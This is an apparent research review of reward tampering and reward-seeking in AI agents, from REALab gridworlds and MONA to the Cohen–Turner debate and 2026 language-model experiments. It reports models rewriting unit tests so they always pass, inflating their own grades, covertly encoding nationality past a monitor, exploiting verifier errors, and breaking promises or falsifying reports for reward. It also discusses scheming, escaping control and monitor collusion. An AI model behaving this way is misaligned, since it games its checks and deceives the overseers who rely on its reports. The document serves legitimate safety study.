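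The method also needs a supervisor who can judge the long-term consequences of actions, including actions the agent never takes. The supervisor has to imagine what those actions would lead to.

### Apples and blocks

In the main experiment, agents collected small apples worth 1 each. They could also stand on a sensor to unlock a room with a large apple, which was worth 10 and ended the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampered if the gap between the written and read feedback ever exceeded 10. They used a neural network instead of people to supply approval. The network had learned the task from true rewards that arrived by a secure route, and it didn't penalize tampering.

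| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards by a secure route | 6% | 14.8 |

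The standard agent ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is the rate of accidents. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that rate.

Most of the drop in tampering came from switching from rewards to short-sighted approval, which cut it from 78% to 26% or 18%. These agents no longer went looking for the blocks and tampered only when collecting apples brought them close to one. Decoupling then removed much of the remaining tampering. It made little difference to the policy-gradient agent's return, since the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 is within the variation between training runs, and each agent had only two runs.

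The detector was a network trained on labeled examples of tampering. It caught every episode in which a standard agent that hadn't trained against it tampered. The agent that did train against it learned to nudge the two blocks in turn, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

In a second task, where the approving network had learned to avoid tampering, all the approval agents tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for the standard agent. Decoupling seems to matter mainly when the supervisor can't recognize tampering and the chance to tamper is close to the agent's normal path.

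Imitation fared worse with corrupted feedback, with one learner's return falling by about half and another's by about three quarters compared with secure feedback. If the agent reads a demonstrated action as a number stored in the blocks, adding a constant turns it into a different action, whereas adding the same constant to every rating doesn't change their ranking.

Uesato and colleagues believed their study was the first to examine tampering incentives experimentally in agents with neural-network policies. It showed that standard agents will tamper when they can, and that a small change to the update rule can remove the incentive. However, the approving network could already do the task, so the experiments didn't address where good approval comes from. Later work addressed that question and moved to language models.

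### MONA and the hidden nationality

The MONA method of Farquhar and colleagues also combines short-sighted optimization with far-sighted approval, but the overseer rates the action the agent takes, not a separately queried one. An action can therefore corrupt its own rating, which decoupled approval prevents when its assumptions hold. Of the agents tested in REALab, the approval agents without decoupling are closest to MONA, and they still tampered when a block lay in their way.

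Besides the coding task and the camera gridworld, Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on loan applications. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A second model penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time, so the first model would get more reward by covertly conveying nationality in the rewrite.

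Ordinary training produced a model that did this. It scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the model described a Welsh applicant's finances kindly and an English applicant's skeptically. When the experimenters changed only the nationality and kept the correct answer the same, this model's score dropped sharply. The MONA model's score didn't change and was about as high as a model can get without using nationality.

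It is less clear that the monitor caused the model to hide the information. In one run the experimenters accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, yet it still encoded nationality covertly. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

Farquhar and colleagues also chose environments that show the problem. They built another one but left it out of the main results. In it, two agents bid against each other in auctions and could gain by taking turns winning at low prices. Such collusion appeared during ordinary training but never became the settled strategy, so the environment couldn't show whether MONA helps.

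In the camera gridworld, Farquhar and colleagues also varied how far ahead the agent optimized and how much random error the approval contained. With noisier approval, the agent had to optimize more than one step ahead to do the task, but even with a lot of noise, it could perform well without hacking at some horizon.

A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward and more hacking. In one decision problem in the paper, an agent that optimizes one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that optimizes two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can also carry out the first half of a long hack if that half looks good by itself.

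### How much the approver has to foresee

How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer's foresight. Suppose the overseer bases its approval of an action on how well the overseer would do afterward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly optimized MONA agent then earns at least as much expected reward as the overseer would, and that the agent is optimal if the overseer is. But it improves on the overseer by only one step at a time.

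In a hypothetical chess position with two candidate moves, the overseer would win 60% of games after a quiet move and 20% after a sacrifice. An agent that knew how to follow up the sacrifice could win 90% of games with it. MONA trains the agent to play the quiet move, because the overseer can't see what the sacrifice is for. Farquhar and colleagues similarly argue that MONA would be unlikely to find AlphaGo's "Move 37", a move in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant.

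An overseer could approve of more plans by relying more on outcomes, but this gradually brings the hacks back. Farquhar and colleagues arrange the options roughly from safest to least safe:

| Basis for approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts personally finishing the task after this action | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rules out plans whose value the overseer can't see |
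| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, judges the action | The predictor may foresee that a hack will pay without reporting that it is a hack |
| The overseer finishes the task, and the result counts | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the result counts | Hacks that work in the simulator pay |
| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the result counts | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

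The main experiments used the second option. Farquhar and colleagues also tested something close to the fourth option on the loan applications. A frozen model made each decision from the rewritten text, and the quality of the decision served as approval for the rewriting. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model responded to that tone. Optimizing only one step ahead didn't help once approval depended on results.

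### Approval from a trained model

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) later made a first attempt at learned approval in the camera gridworld. It began with the data the original team had released for neural-network agents. There, the ordinary agent blocked the camera and hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With exact approval, the MONA agent never hacked and succeeded in 99.9% of cases. Because these figures come from the released files, they confirm the original results but don't independently replicate the training.

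Heath then replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers trained on sample behavior. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behavior, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. Approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and an agent that mostly fails at the task has little chance to hack it. Heath acknowledges this and notes that most settings had a single run. Longer training could bring back the performance, the hacking or both.

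*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments built in 2017 to expose such failures. The environments train an agent on a visible score and evaluate it on a hidden safety score. Directly optimizing the visible score reliably raised it, but didn't improve the hidden score and sometimes lowered it. The paper suggests that standard fixes to exploration and credit assignment may not be enough.

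Kumar and colleagues had objected to these gridworlds in 2020 because the environment fixes the training signal, so it is unclear how an agent trained to maximize one score should learn to maximize another. In REALab, the agent's designer chooses the feedback and can try ratings, demonstrations or decoupled queries instead. The gridworld result therefore shows that language models follow a flawed reward as other agents do. A test of decoupled approval or MONA would also have to give the designer a better signal to choose.

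## Whether a trained system pursues its reward

The standard agents in REALab learned to carry blocks around because carrying them had raised the reward they read during training. AIXI would seize its reward signal for a different reason, which is that it could work out beforehand that seizing it would pay. A trained system might do the same in a situation its training never covered, if four things are true of it:

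1. It plans, meaning that it compares actions by their predicted consequences, far enough ahead for tampering to pay off.
2. It represents the process that produces its reward, such as a sensor, a grader or a piece of code.
3. It values reward, or something so close to reward that tampering would provide it too.
4. It can tamper at little cost, counting the risk that someone notices and stops it.

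AIXI plans and values reward by definition, its mixture includes models of whatever produces its reward, and Ring and Orseau gave it a delusion box it could use without penalty. A trained network may not meet any given one of these four conditions.

The third premise is the most disputed. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argued that a capable enough agent will come to pursue the reward signal itself. The same year, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that training a network with reward doesn't make it value reward.

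### A number seen through a camera

Cohen and his co-authors start with a well-chosen reward. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that gives how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

After a while, two models explain everything the agent has seen:

- The reward is the number that the box displays.
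- The reward is the number that the camera sees.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the camera is closer to the agent's own computation than the box is. BoMAI's reward could similarly be modeled as either the number the operator typed or the number in the archive.

The agent can find out which model is right by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. If the box displays 0.4 and the paper has a 1 on it, the box model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the camera model predicts 1. The reward will be 1, since the software only processes the camera's image. From then on, the agent gets the most reward by controlling the camera's view and stopping anyone from interfering.

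The experiment isn't always worth its cost. Say that honest work earns 0.6 per step, that control of the camera would earn 1, and that the experiment costs 10 units of reward in lost work. The expected gain is the probability of the camera model times 0.4 times the number of steps left:

| Probability of the camera model | Steps left | Expected gain | Worth a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 400 | Yes |
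| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.4 | No |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | No |

### Six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen lists what the argument needs:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information when the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out with a strong bias towards the box model.
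4. Experiments are cheap.
5. Some course of action would give the agent lasting control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest it is possible to win.

The last two assumptions mostly determine how bad the outcome is. An agent that maximizes its chance of high reward for a million years could use almost any amount of energy, and Cohen gives the example of a defense against comets. Writing for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". That conclusion depends on all six assumptions, but the first four and an opportunity are enough for a small act of tampering.

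Cohen thinks that a highly intelligent agent will usually find an experiment that gives up little reward, but the second row of the table shows that this assumption fails for a short-sighted agent. He has also designed an agent not to plan in the way the argument requires, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do plan that way.

The argument depends more on the assumption that the agent has no strong bias towards the box model, and whether that holds depends on the task. A chess program could explain its rewards by "I get reward when I win" or by "I am on a planet with a computer that simulates chess, and I get reward when that computer records a win". The second explanation is so much more complicated that a rational agent would never use a move to test it. But an agent that must already understand cameras and computers to do its job needs only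 a little more detail to represent the camera model.

Designers could try to create the bias. One of the interviewers suggested holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those readings don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could then adopt a slightly longer model, in which reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "doesn't count" button. The extra length would help somewhat, because a simplicity prior favors shorter models. If the exception took 20 bits to describe, the prior would cut the model's odds by a factor of about a million, which would lower the expected gain in the first row from 400 to 0.0004. Cohen would like someone to investigate whether many such exceptions could keep an agent from considering the camera at all.

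The other interviewer objected that a clever agent would find it easier to overwrite the memory cell that stores its reward than to take over the world. Cohen answered that the operators would notice and shut the agent down. With the numbers above, an agent that tampers and gets 100 steps of full reward before the shutdown earns 100, while an agent that works honestly for a million steps earns 600,000. A far-sighted reward maximizer therefore behaves well until it can tamper safely. This makes the argument hard to test, because a weak agent would behave well if the argument were correct.

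The assumption about forming hypotheses is also stronger than it first seems, because it describes an agent that treats reward as evidence about its goal and keeps trying to work out what that goal is. AIXI is such an agent by definition, whereas Turner's argument is about whether training produces one.

### What reward does during training

Turner had in mind policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly without building a model of the world. In their simplest form, they use the same update as decoupled approval, except that the network learns from the reward $r$ that followed the action $a$ it carried out:

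$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Reward appears here as a multiplier that determines how much more likely the network becomes to act the same way in similar situations. AIXI's rule instead adds up predicted rewards every time the agent chooses an action. A policy network can choose actions without receiving $r$ as an input or representing it.

In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button to give a robot reward whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the update strengthens the computations that connect them. Later the robot learns how the button works and considers pressing it. It can predict that doing so would reinforce button-pressing and make it stop tidying up. If it values tidying, it will leave the button alone, for the same reason that Everitt's realistic agent wouldn't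 rewrite its utility function.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot gets reward exactly when trash goes into a red can, then agents that value reward, tidiness or red cans all earn the same reward, and training reinforces them equally. He also points to evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness without producing people who care mainly about it. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that people actually live. It has had no time to adapt human motives to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate such cases and correct the agent in advance.

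Convergence theorems don't settle the question either, because they guarantee that some learning algorithms find the policy with the most reward only if the agent keeps trying every action. An update can reinforce only what the agent has done. If a policy would tamper once in a billion steps, a training run of a million steps has about a 0.1% chance of including any tampering. Turner concedes that a robot that bumped into the button early on would learn to press it, and he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effect of pressing it.

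Training a model-free learner on reward therefore doesn't imply that it values reward. It can still tamper, as the REALab agents did, but it may have learned only a habit of handling blocks. If the experimenters moved the reward from the blocks to a dial, an agent with only that habit would keep carrying blocks, while a planner that valued reward would look for the dial.

Turner accepts that AIXI would hijack its reward. He denies that AIXI is what real training methods approach as they improve.

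### Systems that bring reward back into the decision

The argument is weaker for systems that plan with predictions of reward. In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that works like a human brain, considers one such system, which combines a world model, a part that proposes plans and a part that judges how promising they are. If the programmers connect the reward function to a button on a wall, he expects that the system will generally come to want the button pressed, much as a person wants an addictive drug after a few doses. It would value the button, which is pressed just before reward arrives, and not necessarily the signal inside the computer, but the button is close enough to the signal for the argument about tampering to apply.

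Turner expects less reward-seeking from a planner that searches ahead and scores the resulting positions with a trained network, as game-playing programs do. He suspects the deciding factor is how much of the computation is search done when the system acts. Critics think this exception is too large because it covers many of the strongest reinforcement learners.

Search against a reward model raises a similar problem without any planning by the network. Best-of-$n$ sampling picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, whatever the language model values. The chosen answer can score highly because of an error in the reward model, even if none of the answers was an attempt to exploit such errors.

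Large language models also undermine one of Turner's original reasons for doubting that trained systems pursue reward. He had assumed that a network has no thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training has none to strengthen. But a language model's earlier training data includes text about reinforcement learning, graders and reward hacking. If the model reasons "the grader probably checks only the output format" and then scores well, the update strengthens that reasoning. Turner has acknowledged this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He adds that models may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs chase reward, and might act accordingly. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system whose primary goal is reward.

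Whether a system keeps learning after training also matters. *Two notions of a goal*, which discusses Turner's claim, distinguishes the process that shapes an agent's dispositions from the process by which the agent acts on them. Only the second continues after a training cut-off, but both run at once in people and in agents that never stop learning. Such an agent keeps receiving reward while it works, so it has more chances to discover what controls that reward.

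### Can an agent do well without looking at the score?

Cohen's strongest reply to Turner is the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 rounds of each. Nobody tells it what counts as success. To do well, it has to spend the first rounds finding out what raises the score and the remaining rounds doing it. However one describes this, the agent treats the score as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with the score. Cohen also gives a more casual example, a chatbot that has learned to earn remarks like "perfect, that's great". The remark reaches the chatbot through a physical channel, such as a microphone, and something other than the remark could produce the same signal.

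Cohen thinks part of the disagreement is about wording. Where one person says that a chess program just wants to win, Cohen would say the program is certain that reward comes only from winning. Both expect the same behavior, but Cohen's wording has the advantage of showing how much certainty the good outcome requires.

But the player in the video game example sees its score while it can still act on it, which many trained systems can't do. When a language model is trained, the training algorithm usually receives one reward after the model has finished. The model can guess what a grader will like, but it can't watch the score and adjust. Turner's side can therefore accept Cohen's conclusion for agents that must infer new goals from a visible score, but deny that it extends to a model whose instructions state the task. This reply will apply to fewer systems as developers train more models on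 long tasks with feedback along the way.

### Which motives training favors

More recent work asks what else could earn high reward in training. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, two AI safety researchers, proposed a behavioral selection model for this purpose. As *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains, it starts from the "cognitive patterns" that drive an AI's actions and asks which of them act during training in ways that cause training to keep them. Three kinds do well:

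- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something close to it, such as influence over how the deployed AI behaves.
- Schemers want something else in the long run, and get high reward so that they survive training and can pursue it later.
- Kludges are collections of narrower drives, such as flattering users and hardcoding the answers to tests, that happen to add up to high reward.

In the ideal case all three behave identically in training but differ afterwards. A competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as they became available, while a kludge of habits tuned to the training tasks probably wouldn't manage a strategy it hadn't used before.

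Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, gives two reasons to take reward-seeking seriously. A single goal that applies everywhere is reinforced by every task, and a reward-seeker doesn't need the schemer's extra step of reasoning, which goes unused in training and might gradually disappear. Both reasons apply equally to similar goals, such as maximizing reward over the whole episode, maximizing only the return that follows the current action, or being the agent that developers deploy.

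*Physics of RL* makes the point about general goals with a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking reasoning can start out very unlikely and still dominate after training, if the training tasks are diverse enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, which a simple case may explain. If a habit's strength is its starting strength times the number of tasks that reinforce it, a general habit that starts at a hundredth of the strength of each task-specific one overtakes them after 100 tasks, and one that starts at a thousandth needs 1,000. Turner had noticed this possibility in 2022, but pointed out that varied training also rewards doing the tasks themselves, each time. The toy model doesn't measure the starting strengths in a real language model.

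Byrnes reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about brain-like AI, a variety of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. In *Self dialogue do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs* (February 2025), he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world. In the shorter *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (July 2025), he argues that such rewards lead an AI to feign cooperation while it looks for a chance to escape control. Nearly every reward in the experiments described so far is behaviorist in this sense, but because his argument concerns brain-like AI, it can't be applied directly to language models.

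How far ahead a reward-seeker looks matters as much as what it seeks. An AI that cares only about the current episode has little reason to plan a takeover if the episode ends once it finishes one piece of code, but it might have a reason if it regarded its whole deployment as one episode. This also explains a disagreement about using one AI to monitor another. Cohen expects far-sighted monitors not to interfere with any agent that credibly offers them maximum reward forever. Redwood Research expects a monitor that cares only about the current episode to report a copy of itself when it misbehaves, since hiding the misbehavior would risk the monitor's own reward for no gain. Reporting becomes less likely if attacks are too subtle for developers to recognize, or if the attacker persuades the monitor that it will be rewarded later.

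None of these accounts is complete. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model omits how an AI's reflection on its own motives could change them, though such reflection might be the main influence on those motives. The model also omits anything like culture, through which AIs with memory and contact with each other could change one another's aims after training.

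### Observations that would separate the motives

The fact that a system cheated on a task doesn't show why it did. A model that hardcodes the answers to a test may be pursuing reward, trying to look successful, hiding another goal, or acting out of habit. Its written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. Turner notes that "to get a higher reward" can be loose wording for doing well, a phrase picked up from text about AI, or a description of a step towards some other goal.

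Redwood Research proposes honest tests. Developers give the AI real control over its weights and its training process inside an isolated container, tell it the truth about the situation, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. For idealized motives, the predictions are roughly these:

| What the AI wants | Cheats in training when cheating pays | Sets its reward to the maximum in an honest test |
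|---|---|---|
| The intended task | No | No |
| Reward in the current episode | Yes | Yes |
| Influence in deployment | Yes | No |
| Long-term power | Yes | No |
| A kludge of habits | Yes | Probably not |

A positive result would be strong evidence of reward-seeking, but a negative one would be much less informative, because an AI that wants to be deployed would avoid revealing that it seeks reward. A reward-seeker may also decline if it doesn't believe the offer and suspects that the developers will step in and train against whatever it does. Developers who trained models to pass the test might get a model that no longer believes such offers, or one that seeks influence instead of reward.

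Turner has said what would prove him wrong. A system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, without being told or shown to maximize reward, would have to choose reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across many kinds of task. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal. A stricter version requires the same result from a model that never read about AI, or some other evidence that the model wasn't acting out a stereotype about AI. Such evidence is scarce. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes demonstrations of wireheading as limited, although several experiments have now given language models access to their own scoring.

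An experiment that kept the reward visible would test Turner's view against Cohen's more directly. In a standard experiment on misdirected goals, an agent learns to reach a star that is always at the right-hand edge of the screen. When the experimenters move the star, the agent may still go right. Cohen points out that some of these agents no longer see any reward by then, so they can't correct themselves. An experimenter could instead show the agent its reward throughout, let the reward stop matching performance on the task, and give the agent an easy way to cover the camera without penalty. Cohen's argument implies that a capable agent will try covering the camera and, once that works, keep it covered. On Turner's account, an agent that has come to value the task will keep doing it while its reward falls.

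## Language models that can alter their own scoring

Language models have already tampered with their reward in controlled experiments. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, by Carson Denison and colleagues (2024), reports an early case. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which borrows theories from criminology because the AI literature has no theory of when and why models cheat, cites it as evidence of tampering under constructed conditions.

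Many experiments show whether a model takes an opportunity to cheat without showing what it was after.

### Models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reports a very simple test of opportunity, in which some models set their own reward. There were three conditions:

- **Control:** the model answers a question, and an external score of the answer is its reward.
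- **Honest:** the model also grades its own answer from 0 to 1, but the external score is still its reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's own grade is its reward.

A short lemma in the paper predicts that an ideal reward maximizer will manipulate its reward. Suppose that manipulation always gives a reward of 1 and honest work gives at most $r$. Manipulating at this step is worth at least $1-r$ more than working honestly, because the agent can manipulate at every later step in either case. With $r=0.2$, the advantage is at least 0.8. The setup is Ring and Orseau's delusion box, with an agent that is certain the box exists and faces no penalty for using it.

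The experimenters trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence news summaries. When Llama's own grades for its summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20.

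In the paper, grade inflation is the average grade minus the average external score. For summaries it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest one, so more than half of the inflation appeared even when a higher grade earned no extra reward. Some of this inflation may come from the external score, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. A good summary in different words scores low, so even a fair grade for it would look inflated. For film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition and close to zero or negative in the Honest one.

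Models in the two self-grading conditions saw the same prompt, which didn't indicate whether their grade counted. The difference must have come from training, which reinforced high grades when high reward followed. A model can learn to give high grades this way without having any concept of reward, as Turner's account of reinforcement would suggest. But the lemma predicts the same behavior for an agent that values reward, so the result can't show which explanation is right. The experimenters could have tested this by reversing the rule after training and telling the model that low grades now earned reward. A model with a habit of giving high grades would keep giving them, while a model that seeks reward would switch to low grades.

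Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, probably because it retained arithmetic it could already do. The paper suggests that capable models may treat honest work and wireheading as two sources of reward that add up, but this is doubtful here because a correct answer earned nothing in the Selfgrade condition.

The paper also warns that separating grades from reward may not be enough for models that understand their situation better. Such a model might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it rather than to get reward, and the visible result would be the same.

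### Write access to the tests

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave models a more realistic way to tamper with their scoring. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which have about 3 to 4 billion parameters, on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their code. The prompts never suggested rewriting it. An answer earned a reward of 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test.

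On medium and hard problems, training followed the same course for both models in each of five runs:

1. For about ten steps, many answers rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed because the new tests contained checks that the model's own code couldn't pass.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems and rarely succeeded.
3. After that they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with tests that always passed, and this soon dominated.

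Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to tampering because honest work earned too little. Under their reward scheme, for example, a model whose code always compiles and solves 15% of the problems earns 0.5 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.95 on average, while a successful rewrite earns 3.5. They tested the idea by limiting how many correct answers could count towards each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10, out of 256 answers per step, made the models return to tampering sooner. When they used easier problems instead, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama returned to tampering.

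The delusion-box argument also predicts that an agent will start tampering with its reward sooner if it earns little by doing the task. But training can produce the same pattern in a model that never compares tampering with doing the task. If correct answers are rare, most of the reward follows rewritten tests, so training mostly reinforces rewriting. Phi-4-mini's honesty on easier problems doesn't show that it would leave the tests alone if rewriting them earned reward, since it may never have found a rewrite that worked.

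A comparison in Wu and Tang's results gives better evidence about motive. They also trained models without write access, then gave them access when testing how often they hacked. The table shows hacking rates with access, and the share of problems the models solved without it:

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
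| No write access | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Write access | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Write access, with a penalty from another language model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Write access, with a "shortcut" penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Models trained without access to the tests almost never rewrote them when given the chance during evaluation, whereas models that had earned reward by rewriting tests did so most of the time. This looks more like a trained habit than a general pursuit of reward, although models this small may also have failed to recognize the opportunity.

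The shortcut penalty uses a signal from inside the model. Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed mainly in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut, and used 60 of the pairs to find the average difference in the model's internal activity. They treated this difference as a direction and measured how far the activity for an answer pointed along it. This measure scored 97 at distinguishing hacked from honest answers, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Similar directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 51 and 57, and those for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less consistently than the shortcut direction.

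Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking. This is evidence against the models scheming to deceive their evaluators, but it doesn't rule out reward-seeking. One of Wu and Tang's shortcut sentences describes closing support tickets without fixing anything because the metric rewards closures, so the direction may have captured the pursuit of a score as well as shortcut-taking.

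The penalty reduces the learning signal from high-reward answers that point strongly in the shortcut direction. It also lowered the hacking rate in two newer models, from 79.0% to 18.1% in one and from 75.2% to 16.0% in the other. Wu and Tang acknowledge that denying write access would be simpler in practice, and they present the setup as a stress test. MONA wouldn't have helped, because the whole hack happens within a single answer.

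### Mistakes that the checker accepts

A model can also earn undeserved reward from a checker that it can't alter. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training with an automatic verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. A model that exploits these errors is reward hacking without tampering with the verifier, as is one that crashes its opponent's chess program when a sloppy judge counts the crash as a win.

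Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then $p(1-q)$. Training raises $p$, but this doesn't guarantee more correct answers. If $p$ goes from 0.6 to 0.7 while $q$ goes from 0.3 to 0.5, correctness falls from 0.42 to 0.35. In general, correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots denote rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost because more of the accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers overall.

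Accepted errors can become more common because each one reinforces the behavior that produced it. Moya and colleagues varied the starting value of $q$ in a simple simulated learner. During training, correctness rose when $q$ started at 0.1, rose and then fell when it started at 0.3, and fell throughout when it started at 0.5.

They also prove that it's impossible to tell from the training record alone whether any accepted answers are wrong. The record contains the prompts, the answers, the verifier's decisions and the model's parameters, but these would all be the same if every accepted answer were correct. Everitt and colleagues' robot likewise couldn't tell whether its reward sensor was working or reversed. Both results assume no outside knowledge. A monitor that understands the task, such as the language model that penalized hacking in Wu and Tang's experiment, has information that the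 verifier's record lacks.

Moya and colleagues tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were right, so the model could pass by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier would accept and 40% answers that it would reject. After 20 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

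Reward-seeking alone can't explain this result, because a correct answer earned exactly as much reward as a copied hint. The model probably came to copy hints because copying was easier and it had already learned how in earlier training. The result fits a collection of narrow habits better than a general tendency to seek reward.

Moya and colleagues fixed the problem by auditing accepted answers to check whether they were actually correct. Their correction makes the audited errors less likely, but leaves out any part of the change that would alter how fast acceptance is currently growing. The probability it takes from accepted errors must therefore go to correct answers. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

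The theorem behind the correction assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model might produce. A quarter may have been enough here because most of the errors came from one source, the misleading hint. A checker with many unrelated gaps would be a harder test.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to test models' motives directly, keeping the task the same and changing what the model believes will earn reward. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs affect its behavior.

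Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable because the model may not believe it or may think it is a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized such a test and sided with the user. Højmark and colleagues instead train the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals that describe what the grader wants. The documents never show an AI acting on this information, so the model has no example to imitate.

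A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style might still assume that users like it too. Each set of documents therefore gives the grader and some other party opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers feature $f$ and the developer $D$ prefers its opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of answers with feature $f$, the measure is

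$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

A model that always follows the grader scores 1, one that always follows the developer scores −1, and one that ignores both scores 0.

To check the method, the experimenters trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, but in three of four sets of tasks it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version slightly favouring the grader.

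They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one scenario, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and must break the promise to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it did so:

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
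|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late copy had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so most of the change came from learning that honesty would be rewarded. The pattern was similar in a second scenario, in which the model could falsify a report.

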